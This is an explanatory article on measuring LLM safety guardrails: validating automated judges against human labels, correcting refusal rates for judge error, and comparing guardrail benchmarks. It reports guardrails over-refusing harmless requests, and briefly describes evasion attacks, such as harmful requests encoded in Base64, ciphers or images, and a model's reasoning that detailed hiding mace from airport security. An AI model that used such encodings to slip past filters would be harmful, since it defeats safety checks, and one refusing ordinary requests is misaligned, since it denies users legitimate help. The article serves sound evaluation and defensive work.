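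Disagreement can also come from the policy. One prompt in Reynolds's test asked a model to give away a secret code. The model refused, but repeated the code while explaining why. Two careful judges could disagree about this answer, because one might assess whether the model refused and the other whether it protected the secret. Reynolds would record the two judgements separately. In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, the third guardrail, Llama-Guard, agreed much less with the other two than those two did with each other. Its categories come from Meta's usage policy, and among sentences that simpler filters had passed, about two thirds of those it flagged concerned intellectual property or privacy. Much of that disagreement is probably about what should be forbidden rather than what the sentences mean.

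The argument for giving each request a single label is that a guardrail has to choose one response even when judges disagree. Somebody has to decide which view prevails, and a written policy at least makes that decision public. Judges also often disagree because they are tired, the instructions are vague or they misread a sentence, and keeping those labels would treat mistakes as opinions.

Testers can partly separate inconsistent labeling from real disagreement by having the same judges relabel some items a few weeks later. Judges who contradict their own earlier labels about as often as they contradict each other are probably being inconsistent, and clearer instructions may help. If each judge is consistent but differs from the others, the disagreement is probably real, or comes from different readings of the policy. Reynolds has an adjudicator look for the cause of each disagreement, such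 as a coding mistake, missing context, a badly worded item or a conflict between criteria. Items that still have no stable label stay in the data, marked as ambiguous.

For a guardrail benchmark, it makes sense to calculate the main success rates from one label per request under a published policy, and also to release every judge's vote. A stricter reader can then count a request as high-stakes if even one judge in five thought it was.

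## What happens when judges are checked against people

When two automated judges disagree about an answer, their labels alone can't show which one is right. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had this problem with three safety classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open language models 346 harmful questions, each in four versions that varied which documents, if any, the model was given to read, and ran the classifiers on all 6,920 answers. The table shows the share of answers each classifier flagged as unsafe.

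| Topic of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All 20 topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall flag rates are fairly close, partly because large differences between topics cancel out. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that include ShieldGemma. At these flag rates, a kappa of about 0.47 means that around 9% of the answers were flagged by both LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, and around 22% by at least one of them.

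Some of this disagreement comes from the classifiers' policies. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud doesn't fit well under any of them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if at least two classifiers flagged it. Because ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud, LlamaGuard and WildGuard nearly always both had to flag a fraud answer for it to count as unsafe.

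The paper reports no human check of the three classifiers, so the true share of unsafe answers could be 14%, 20% or something outside that range. When the researchers read some answers, they found harmful ones that the classifiers' vote had passed as safe. Differences between models and between document conditions looked broadly the same whichever classifier was used, so those comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

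### Eight checks with human labels

To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the answers it judged, then compare the two sets of labels. The people should work blind, without seeing the judge's verdicts, because someone unsure about an answer may otherwise go along with the judge.

Three other papers each checked two judges, one for harmful answers and one for refusals of harmless requests. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, needed both to measure the effects of a training method. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, tested a defence against jailbreaks, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested guardrails on harmful requests hidden in code, ciphers and images. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also checked two more judges by hand. One decided whether an answer contained the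 harmful information the question asked for, and the other decided why a model had refused.

| Paper | What the judge decides | Answers checked | Labellers | Blind to the judge | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | Harmful answer or not | 80 | The researchers | Not stated | 91%, kappa 0.82 |
| Irpan and colleagues | Harmless request refused or not | 104 | The researchers | Not stated | 79%, kappa 0.58 |
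| Yin and colleagues | Harmful answer or not | 50 per type of attack | Three experts, majority vote | Not stated | 0.983 |
| Yin and colleagues | Harmless request refused or not | 400 | Three experts, majority vote | Not stated | 0.896 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answer or not | 100 | Human labellers | Yes | Kappa 0.68 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmless request refused or not | 100 | Human labellers | Yes | Kappa 0.79 |
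| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Harmful information given or not | 100 | The two researchers | Not stated | 95–96%, kappa 0.90–0.92 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Reason for refusing | 100 | The two researchers | Not stated | 84–85%, kappa 0.71–0.73 |

The judge with the most concrete task had the highest kappas. It had a reference answer for every question and only had to check whether the model's answer contained the same information.

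In two of the three papers that checked both kinds of judge, the refusal judge agreed with people less often than the harm judge. This complicates guardrail tests, because measuring a low false-refusal rate requires an accurate judge. In the third, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, but they had deliberately included the harmful-request answers that were hardest to grade.

### What a deliberately hard sample can show

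Irpan and colleagues also chose difficult answers on purpose. They took two of their trained models with similar performance and picked random prompts where the judge had labeled the two models' answers differently. They reasoned that such answers were more likely to be borderline.

The researchers then assumed that chance agreement was 50%, which gives kappas of 0.82 and 0.58. Chance agreement normally has to be calculated from how often the judge and the researchers each used each label, but 50% may be right here. On every prompt they picked, the judge had labelled one answer a refusal and the other a non-refusal. If the researchers labelled both answers, half of the judge's labels were "refused", so someone labelling without reading the answers would match half of the judge's labels on average, however often they chose "refused".

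If the researchers labelled only one answer per prompt, the judge's labels might not have been evenly split. For example, if one label had made up 80% of the judge's labels and 80% of the researchers', chance agreement would have been 68%, and the kappa for refusals would have been 0.34 instead of 0.58.

The selection of prompts has a larger effect than the chance correction. Suppose two models behave the same way on 90% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and the judge mislabels a random 5% of all answers. Its labels for the two models would differ on about 176 prompts. On about 86 of those, the models behaved the same and the judge got one answer wrong. People who labelled both answers to all 176 prompts would disagree with the judge on about 24% of those answers, although it mislabels only 5% of answers overall.

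An agreement rate of 79% on this kind of sample could therefore come from a fairly good judge. But the sample can't show how good the judge is on ordinary answers, because it leaves out every prompt where the two labels matched, including any where both were wrong. The sample also has only 104 answers, so the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 70% to 86%, before accounting for answers that came in pairs.

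Irpan and colleagues considered their agreement rates acceptable given the difficulty of the sample. That seems reasonable for a quick check that the judge isn't badly broken. To report an accurate false-refusal rate, they would also have needed people to label a random sample of answers.

### Is the judge as good as a person?

Yin and colleagues checked their refusal judge on 200 answers to ordinary instructions and 200 answers to harmless prompts that look suspicious. Three experts independently labelled every answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of seven language models, had an agreement of 0.896 with the experts' majority label. Agreement among the experts was 0.904, so the model looks almost as good as a person.

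However, the two figures aren't comparable. The experts' figure compares individuals, who each make mistakes, while the judge's figure compares the judge with a majority vote, which removes most of those mistakes.

If both figures are shares of answers and each expert independently mislabels 5%, two experts would agree on 90.5% of answers, close to the reported 0.904. The majority vote of three such experts would be wrong on only 0.7% of answers, and a fourth would match that vote about 94% of the time. The judge would have to mislabel about 10% of answers, twice as many as an expert, to match the vote only 89.6% of the time.

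GPT-4o was the best judge of harmful answers, with an agreement of 0.983, compared with 0.991 for the experts. The same calculation gives error rates of about 1.7% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for an expert. Both estimates assume that the experts don't make the same mistakes.

Yin and colleagues don't say which agreement statistic they used. Their figure of 0.896 can't be the share of matches among 400 answers, since 358 matches would give 0.895 and 359 would give 0.898. They may have left out a few answers or used a statistic that corrects for chance.

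They also don't report how many of the 400 answers were refusals, so readers can't tell whether the judge did better than one that never labels anything a refusal.

Choosing the best of seven judges and reporting its score on the same answers also inflates that score a little. The seven scores ranged from 0.859 to 0.896, and the runner-up scored 0.892, so several of the judges may be about equally good.

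### How the answer categories change agreement

Zhang and colleagues use a judge that gives each response to a harmless request one of three labels. A direct answer attempts the question, even if inaccurately. A direct refusal states that the model will not answer. An indirect refusal suggests an alternative without answering. The false-refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal, and the kappa of 0.79 measures agreement on whether a response is an answer or a refusal of either kind.

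Merging labels this way can raise kappa a lot because it removes disagreements about the kind of refusal. Here is an invented set of 100 answers with the same three labels.

| | Judge: direct answer | Judge: direct refusal | Judge: indirect refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: direct answer | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Person: direct refusal | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Person: indirect refusal | 5 | 7 | 8 |

With three labels, the person and the judge agree on 76 answers and kappa is 0.57. Merging the two kinds of refusal, without changing any of their decisions, raises agreement to 90 answers and kappa to 0.79.

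The kappa should use the same categories as the published result. If the false-refusal rate counts every refusal, the merged kappa is the relevant one. If the testers report indirect refusals separately, the merged kappa doesn't show that the judge and the person each called 20 answers indirect but agreed on only 8 of them.

A missing category can do more damage. The refusal judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* had to choose between a refusal for safety reasons, a refusal for lack of information, and "other". It had no category for answers that weren't refusals. The two researchers agreed with each other on 92% of the sample and with the judge on about 85%. Nearly all of their disagreements with the judge were about answers they didn't consider refusals. In one such answer, the model apologised for having no access to the documents and then answered from general knowledge.

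This judge received 4,065 answers that an earlier step had classified as refusals. If the sample was typical, about 600 of them weren't refusals. This estimate is rough because the researchers spread the sample across models and categories instead of drawing it at random.

Automated judges sometimes return no label. The refusal judge returned nothing for 4% of the answers, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted as "other". Most of the answers they read in that group looked like safety refusals. Their judge of harmful information returned nothing for 5% of answers, which they counted as containing no harmful information. A missing-label rate of 4% or 5% would be larger than the false-refusal rate of many guardrails, so testers should publish the number of missing labels.

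A judge's results also depend on the wording of its instructions. Models that receive a request in code or in an image often repeat it instead of answering. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count a repeated harmless question as an indirect refusal, and not to count a repeated harmful request as a harmful answer. Without these additions, they say, the measured attack success rate would have been too high and the false-refusal rate too low. They acknowledge that their figures are therefore not strictly comparable with results from the original instructions. A team that rewrites a judge's instructions needs to check the judge against people again.

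Changing the judge model has a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their judge, gpt-5-mini, with the smaller gpt-5-nano, the measured attack success rate rose by 0 to 14 percentage points across 15 combinations of guardrail and defence. The ranking of the defences stayed the same for every guardrail. They also tried the official classifier for HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests they were using. Its kappa on the same 100 human labels was 0.61, compared with 0.68 for gpt-5-mini, and 15 of the answers were too long for it to process in full.

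### Judges can fail on the labels that matter most

The judges in Reynolds's test had trouble recognising partial successes, and one also had trouble recognising risk. Across six types of label, that judge matched Reynolds's own labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, but most of those figures are close to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label. It scored worse than that baseline when judging whether an output was risky, and it matched his label on none of the outputs he had marked as risky.

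For four of the six types, Reynolds had too few prompts to distinguish the judge's kappa from that of a judge that always gives the same label. He also calls his labels provisional, so his results are weak evidence about language-model judges in general.

Refusals of harmless requests are usually rare. If a chatbot refuses 2% of them, a random sample of 100 answers will contain about two refusals, far too few to show how well a judge recognises them. Testers usually have to add more refusals to the sample, which also changes the kappa.

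Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are missed refusals or answers mislabeled as refusals. If half of the responses in a sample are refusals, a kappa of 0.79 means that the judge and the people disagree on 10.5% of responses. With that judge, a true false-refusal rate of 2% would be measured as 1.6% if all its mistakes were missed refusals, or as about 23% if they were all answers mislabeled as refusals.

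### When experts disagree

For high-stakes topics, the people checking the judge may need professional training, and professionals don't always agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a review by clinicians of more than 1,800 model answers in serious mental-health situations. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

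Disagreement among clinicians limits what a check against one clinician can show. If clinicians agree 74% of the time and their disagreements are independent mistakes, each is wrong on about 15% of answers. Even a perfect judge would match a single clinician only about 85% of the time. It would match the majority vote of three clinicians about 94% of the time, so labels from several experts are worth the extra cost.

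Some of the disagreement probably isn't anyone's mistake. Two psychiatrists can read the same answer to a suicidal user and disagree about whether it should have mentioned a crisis line sooner.

The clinicians rated answers, but a guardrail that sends people in crisis to a more careful model has to recognise the crisis from the request. Experts could disagree more or less about requests than about answers, so testers would need to measure that disagreement separately.

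### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the rate that people would have reported. The method comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Here, sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as not refused. Both describe the judge, not the guardrail. The judge's reported refusals are the real ones it recognised plus the answers it mistook for refusals:

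observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge reports that a chatbot refused 80 of 1,000 harmless requests, or 8%. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the true refusal rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. The chatbot refused about 35 requests, and the judge correctly identified about 32 of those refusals. The other 48 or so, more than half of the refusals it reported, were answers it misclassified.

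When refusals are rare, the result depends mainly on specificity. With the sensitivity still at 0.90, small changes in specificity have large effects.

| Judge's specificity | Corrected refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 5.7% |
| 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.93 | 1.2% |
| 0.91 | −1.2% |

By contrast, lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 while keeping the specificity at 0.95 only raises the corrected rate from 3.5% to 4.0%.

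### The added uncertainty

Testers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected rate is less certain than the observed one. Suppose people labelled 100 real refusals, of which the judge recognised 90, and 200 other answers, of which it labelled 190 correctly. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[V(observed) + (1 − *t*)² × V(specificity) + *t*² × V(sensitivity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

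where *t* is the corrected rate and V is the variance of each estimate, *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* for a share *r* measured on *n* items. The 95% interval for the observed rate is about 6.3% to 9.7%. For the corrected rate it is about −0.4% to 7.5%, more than twice as wide. The data are consistent with a chatbot that refuses almost nothing and with one that refuses 7% of harmless requests.

About three quarters of this uncertainty comes from measuring specificity on only 200 human-labelled non-refusals. Running the chatbot on a million more harmless requests would barely narrow the interval, which would still extend about 3.4 percentage points either side of the corrected rate. If people labelled 2,000 non-refusals instead, and the judge was still right on 95% of them, the interval would shrink to about 1.3% to 5.8%, even with only 1,000 test requests.

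*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, applies the correction to language-model judges. Their confidence interval covers uncertainty from both the test and the human labels, and they propose a way to divide labelling between refusals and other answers. In this example, nearly all the labelling should go to answers that aren't refusals, since uncertainty about sensitivity hardly affects the result.

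### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the human-labelled sample. A deliberately hard sample like the one Irpan and colleagues used breaks this assumption. If a judge's specificity is 0.97 on ordinary answers but only 0.80 on the hard ones, using the lower figure would turn an observed rate of 8% into a corrected rate of −17%.

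A judge's error rates can also differ between benign and high-stakes requests. Suppose the same judge labels 95% of the chatbot's responses to 300 high-stakes requests as refusals. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected refusal rate is 106%, which is impossible. The judge's sensitivity is probably higher for these requests because refusals of dangerous requests are blunter and easier to recognise. Testers should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for the two groups.

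Comparisons between guardrails have the same weakness. Suppose two chatbots both have a false-refusal rate of 8% according to the judge, but one gives more cautious answers, which the judge more often misclassifies as refusals. If the judge's specificity is 0.95 for the plainer chatbot and 0.93 for the cautious one, their true rates are 3.5% and 1.2%. Using one specificity for both would give them the same corrected rate.

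If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero. If they add up to only slightly more than 1, small errors in either produce large changes in the corrected rate. A negative corrected rate usually means that the specificity estimate is too low or that sampling error is large relative to a very low refusal rate. Reporting it as zero is reasonable for a single test, but doing so before averaging many results makes the average too high.

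The correction also treats the human labels as correct. If the labellers share a mistaken idea of what counts as a refusal, the corrected rate will include their mistake.

When refusals are rare, testers can avoid most of these problems by having people read every answer the judge called a refusal, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many refusals the judge missed. In the example, they would read 80 answers and find about 32 real refusals. If they also read 300 of the other 920 answers and found one refusal, they would estimate about three in all 920, for a total of 35, or 3.5%. The 95% interval for the total would run from about 33 to 49 refusals among these 1,000 answers. This method takes 380 human labels, compared with 300 for the formula's much wider interval, and it doesn't rely on error rates measured on other answers.

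## What benchmark comparisons of guardrails have found

Comparisons that run many guardrails on the same items often contradict one another. Google's ShieldGemma blocked a lot of harmless text in one comparison and missed almost every violation in another. The results differ partly because each test set defines danger differently, and probably also because of how testers set up each guardrail.

### Strict and lenient guardrails

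*TRACE* tests 18 guardrails on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a public collection of harmful requests disguised with ten kinds of attack, and the safe ones come from WildChat. Four small reasoning models answered the prompts. Two of them were modified versions that rarely refuse, so there were many dangerous answers for the guardrails to catch. Three larger language models then labelled, by majority vote, each prompt, each answer and the reasoning before it.

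The reasoning needs its own check because it can be unsafe even when the answer is safe. When a prompt asked how to get mace past airport security, one model's reasoning described ways to hide the mace before the model refused in its answer.

Many of the guardrails had a clear tendency towards one kind of mistake.

| Tendency | Guardrails |
|---|---|
| Far more false refusals than misses | ShieldGemma 2B and 9B, LlamaGuard-2 |
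| Far more misses than false refusals | LlamaGuard-1, LlamaGuard-3-8B, LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Balanced on prompts | PolyGuard-8B |
| Balanced on reasoning and answers | YuFeng-XGuard-8B |

The balanced guardrails had these rates.

| Guardrail | Text it judged | Benign-allow rate | Intercept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 90.9% | 90.4% |
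| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Reasoning | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Answers | 85.2% | 89.4% |

If PolyGuard-8B's false-positive rate held in real traffic, it would wrongly block about 91,000 of every million requests. That is too many for even this guardrail to refuse requests in a product without another check.

At least five of the 18 guardrails had a lower F1 than a filter that stopped every prompt would have: LlamaGuard-1, the smaller LlamaGuard-3, LlamaGuard-4 and both versions of ShieldGemma. Such a filter would score about 70%, because slightly more than half of the prompts were unsafe. Lenient guardrails such as LlamaGuard-4 score below it partly because F1 gives high scores to filters that stop everything.

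ShieldGemma 2B had an F1 of 49% on prompts, and its precision was even lower, so fewer than half of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Since more than half of all the prompts were unsafe, it must have flagged harmless prompts at a higher rate than harmful ones. Flagging the same number of prompts at random would have done better. A working classifier rarely does worse than chance, so there may have been a problem with the model's instructions or with how the testers read its output.

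### When the labels may be wrong

The guardrails did especially badly on prompts that hide a request in a code such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher. PolyGuard-8B's F1 on prompts fell from 91% to 5%, and WildGuard's fell from 86% to 0%. *TRACE* concludes that guardrails remain vulnerable to this attack.

The published scores suggest that the labels are also part of the problem. Both sizes of ShieldGemma have identical F1 scores on the coded prompts, the reasoning and the answers, in both languages. Both models would get these scores if they flagged every one of 271 items and 84 of the prompts were labelled unsafe. But all the coded prompts come from S-Eval, the source of the unsafe prompts. If the figure of 84 is right, the labelling models marked more than two thirds of the coded prompts as safe, probably because they couldn't decode them either. A guardrail that decoded and blocked one of those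 prompts would then lose points for a false refusal.

Other features of the test could favour particular guardrails. Octopus, a guardrail from Alibaba, was trained on 200,000 examples from S-Eval. YuFeng-XGuard, also from Alibaba, shares several authors with S-Eval. One of the three labelling models belongs to the Qwen family, as do the base models of YuFeng-XGuard, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which had the highest scores on prompts. *TRACE* suggests that Qwen models are a better base for guardrails. The scores may also be high because related models tend to label the same content unsafe, although the other two labelling models could outvote the Qwen one.

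The guardrails had the most trouble judging reasoning, with an average F1 of 66%, compared with 71% on answers and 76% on prompts. Part of the lead on prompts arises because a larger share of them were unsafe, which raises F1. The gap between answers and reasoning is better evidence that reasoning is harder to judge, because about 45% of the items were unsafe in both cases. WildGuard had the largest drop, from 86% on prompts to 60% on reasoning. Lower scores on reasoning are unsurprising, since most of these guardrails were trained on prompts and answers.

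Three of the guardrail families also explain their decisions. When *TRACE* compared these explanations with the passages the labelling models had quoted as evidence, the overlap was below 15 out of 100. A human reviewer who receives a flagged conversation would probably still have to find the dangerous passage without much help.

### The same guardrail in different fields

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on requests from eight fields, including finance, law and social media. The benchmark, also called GuardSet-X, is unrelated to the guardrail PolyGuard. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 official policy documents. They had language models with few safety restrictions write items that broke a rule, then had models turn these into harmless items on the same topic.

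Kang and colleagues give the intercept rate, *I*, and F1 for each field. If the harmful and harmless halves are the same size, these two figures determine the false-refusal rate, *F*:

*F* = 2*I* / F1 − *I* − 1.

Each cell in the table gives the published intercept rate, followed by the false-refusal rate estimated with this formula.

| Guardrail | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
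| Granite Guardian 3B | 82% / 48% | 86% / 4% | 74% / 11% | 55% / 17% |
| WildGuard | 85% / 39% | 77% / 1% | 64% / 3% | 50% / 33% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 36% / 10% | 83% / 74% | 87% / 92% | 36% / 5% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 55% / 22% | 61% / 47% | 66% / 67% | 29% / 20% |
| GPT-4o as a guardrail | 78% / 25% | 76% / 0% | 56% / 1% | 33% / 2% |

The estimates are rough. For ShieldGemma 2B, the formula gives rates above 100% in two fields, so the published scores are probably averages over smaller categories. But the differences between fields are too large to be rounding errors. Granite Guardian 3B would be a fairly good filter for a bank but would block about half of the harmless messages on a social network. LlamaGuard 2 blocks little on social media but nearly everything in law.

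Upgrading to a newer version of a guardrail doesn't always help. On rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, LlamaGuard 2 caught 60% of violations, the 8B version of LlamaGuard 3 caught 25%, and LlamaGuard 4 caught 3%. On messaging posts, the same three models caught 36%, 49% and 55%. A company that switched from LlamaGuard 2 to LlamaGuard 4 because of the messaging results would lose most of its protection against GDPR violations.

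A larger model wasn't always better. Granite Guardian's 3B version had a higher F1 than its 5B version in both finance and law. Kang and colleagues also found that guardrails did better on conversations than on single requests, and that most were still vulnerable to text an attacker added to mislead them.

A guardrail can have a low intercept rate because its policy is narrower than the test's. ShieldGemma 2B caught none of the finance or law violations, but a forged court filing doesn't obviously belong to any of the four categories the model covers. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught no more than about 13% of violations in any field, perhaps for a similar reason. These results are a good reason not to use either product to enforce financial rules, but they are weak evidence about how well each product does the job it was built for.

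The table's GPT-4o row is relevant to whether a company needs a specialised guardrail or could just ask a general model to classify requests. GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the 19 in all three social-media categories. Specialised guardrails did better in every other field, though only slightly in finance, but GPT-4o had a low estimated false-refusal rate in those fields. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current general model might well catch more.

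### Should the intercept rate come first?

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends putting the intercept rate first for clinical tools, child safety and other products where a single miss can be unacceptable. For social platforms, consumer chatbots and creative tools, it recommends putting the benign-allow rate first, because a few misses are tolerable and false refusals frustrate legitimate users.

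Even when interception is the priority, guardrails shouldn't be ranked by intercept rate alone. LlamaGuard 2 has the highest intercept rate in law of the 19 guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested, at 87%. But by the estimate in the table, it also stops about 92% of harmless legal requests, so it seems unable to tell the two kinds apart. A filter that stopped 87% of requests at random would, on average, intercept as many harmful requests and refuse slightly fewer harmless ones. A better method is to compare intercept rates at a false-refusal rate that is acceptable for the product.

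Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, plots both rates for each guardrail so readers can apply their own priorities. It ran specialised guardrails, a moderation service from OpenAI and two general models on 7,232 prompts from three public sets. The largest set, ToxicChat, has 5,083 prompts from users of a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic. Another 1,699 prompts came from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest.

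The main figure is still the average F1 over the three sets, which obscures how different they are. A guardrail that catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones would have an F1 of about 92% on XSTest and 70% on ToxicChat. The scatter plot of these two rates is more useful for choosing a guardrail.

The chipmaker NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison and made several of the guardrails tested. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes the instructions it used for every guardrail, so others can repeat the test. The conflict of interest remains, because a partner could still influence which datasets or rivals to include, though the published method contains no evidence that NVIDIA did so.

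The published instructions also show that the tester contributes to a guardrail's result. Artificial Analysis ran NVIDIA's guardrails with their built-in or documented instructions. ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard are designed to take a policy from the user, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each. Its policy for ShieldGemma covers fraud, privacy and cyberattacks, which are outside the model's four advertised categories. A ShieldGemma score therefore reflects both the model and the tester's instructions, which may help explain why its scores differ so much between comparisons.

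The choice of test sets also limits the results. All three sets date from 2023 or 2024, so the newer guardrails may have been trained on them or on similar data. The research institute Ai2 built both WildGuardTest and WildGuard, one of the guardrails compared. A Stanford page that collects results from 81 models marks the XSTest questions of Röttger and colleagues as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models well.

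### Borderline questions and ordinary requests

Which guardrail appears too strict depends on the set of harmless requests used to test it. *PGuard* (2026) compares Alibaba's new guardrail, also called PGuard, with eight others. PGuard reads the main model's internal activity instead of running a separate model. The comparison uses two sets of borderline requests, XSTest and OR-Bench, and two sets of more ordinary ones, WildChat and Alpaca. Alpaca is a set of instructions that researchers generated with a language model. For some of the guardrails, the table gives the percentage of requests each one stopped.

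| Guardrail | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| GradSafe | 14.89 | 5.93 | 0.14 | 1.45 |
| PGuard-ema on Qwen3-8B | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |
| PGuard-ema on Qwen3.5-9B | 14.49 | 12.77 | 0.37 | 7.14 |

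The same guardrail can look strict or lenient depending on the test set. The block rate of PGuard-ema on Qwen3-8B was about 40 times as high on XSTest as on Alpaca. Guardrails can also rank differently on the two borderline sets. WildGuard blocked far fewer requests than YuFeng-XGuard on XSTest but far more on OR-Bench.

A guardrail's rank on borderline questions was also a poor guide to its rank on real conversations. YuFeng-XGuard had the lowest average rate of the 14 configurations on the two borderline sets, but the third-highest rate on WildChat. GradSafe was near the middle on the borderline sets but had the lowest rate on WildChat.

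*PGuard* treats WildChat as benign traffic, but guardrails may have been right to block some of it. WildChat includes conversations that its creators marked as unsafe, so *TRACE* used only the ones they marked as safe. If Alibaba's team didn't remove the unsafe ones, a rate of 10% or 15% includes correct blocks as well as false refusals, and a lenient guardrail would look better than it is.

GradSafe may have benefited from this. Its F1 on S-Eval's disguised attacks was 0.38, compared with 0.94 for YuFeng-XGuard. If that test contained only harmful prompts, GradSafe caught about 24% of them. Blocking only 1.45% of WildChat is less impressive if the guardrail also misses most attacks.

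The original XSTest has 250 safe questions, so every false-refusal rate in the table's XSTest column should be a multiple of 0.4 percentage points. None is, so the team must have scored a different or enlarged version, and these rates may not be comparable with those from other studies of XSTest.

Alibaba was testing its own product, PGuard, and its choice of settings may have favored PGuard. It calibrated PGuard's thresholds on separate validation data but generally ran the competing guardrails with their default settings. It ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which raises that model's false-refusal rate.

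PGuard also comes in several versions, and the results the paper highlights don't all come from the same one. Two versions built on Qwen3.5-9B had the F1 of 0.836 on text requests reported in the paper's summary, but they stopped nearly 14% of borderline requests on average. PGuard-ema on Qwen3-8B stopped only 6% and had an F1 of 0.827. Many companies would probably choose the latter, because its F1 is only slightly lower and it made less than half as many false refusals on these sets.

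Checking the answer usually produced fewer false refusals than checking the request. Qwen3Guard-Gen stopped 13% of requests but 4% of answers in WildChat, and 13% of requests but 2% of answers in XSTest. Alarming questions often have plainly harmless answers, which are easier to classify. PolyGuard was an exception on XSTest, where it stopped 4% of requests and 22% of answers.

*PGuard* also tried passing flagged answers to a slower guardrail that reasons before deciding. On Alpaca, PGuard flagged 0.215% of answers, and the second check reduced the share blocked to 0.056%, or 16 answers. On S-Eval's attacks, the combination scored 96.7, compared with 95.2 for PGuard alone. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, because the second guardrail checked only flagged answers and so could not catch attacks that PGuard had missed.

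### Ranking complete chatbots

A company that buys access to a chatbot usually gets the model and the provider's guardrails together. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that compares 56 models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The index combines adapted versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench with a new set that applies common attack techniques.

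The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the labels easier to defend, but a buyer will learn little from the scores about how a guardrail handles ambiguous requests.

The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, and gives the refusal rate more weight. The choice of weight can decide the ranking. Suppose chatbot A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while chatbot B refuses 90% and answers 98%. With equal weights, B scores 94 and A scores 89. If the refusal rate counts three times as much, A scores 93.5 and B scores 92. The two tie when the refusal rate has about 69% of the weight.

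If the index is an ordinary weighted average, a chatbot that refuses everything gets full credit for refusing harmful requests. If those refusals are weighted three to one over answers to harmless requests, it would score 75 out of 100, ahead of a chatbot that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones. Few people would choose the first chatbot, which is a good reason to look at the two component rates before the index.

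Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by the risk of their answers to harmful requests and shows in brackets how often they refuse harmless ones. The refusal rate doesn't affect the ranking, so a model that refused everything would come first.

### Refusals by the service and by the model

A chatbot's refusal may come from a guardrail in the provider's service or from the model itself. Artificial Analysis examines the two separately. It tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, where such guardrails may be running. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers.

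This difference exists because the index simulates a determined attacker, who can download an open model and leave out any guardrail. That makes sense for measuring misuse, but it means the index compares complete systems with bare models. A company that plans to run an open model behind a guardrail should expect the combined system to refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, than the model's score implies.

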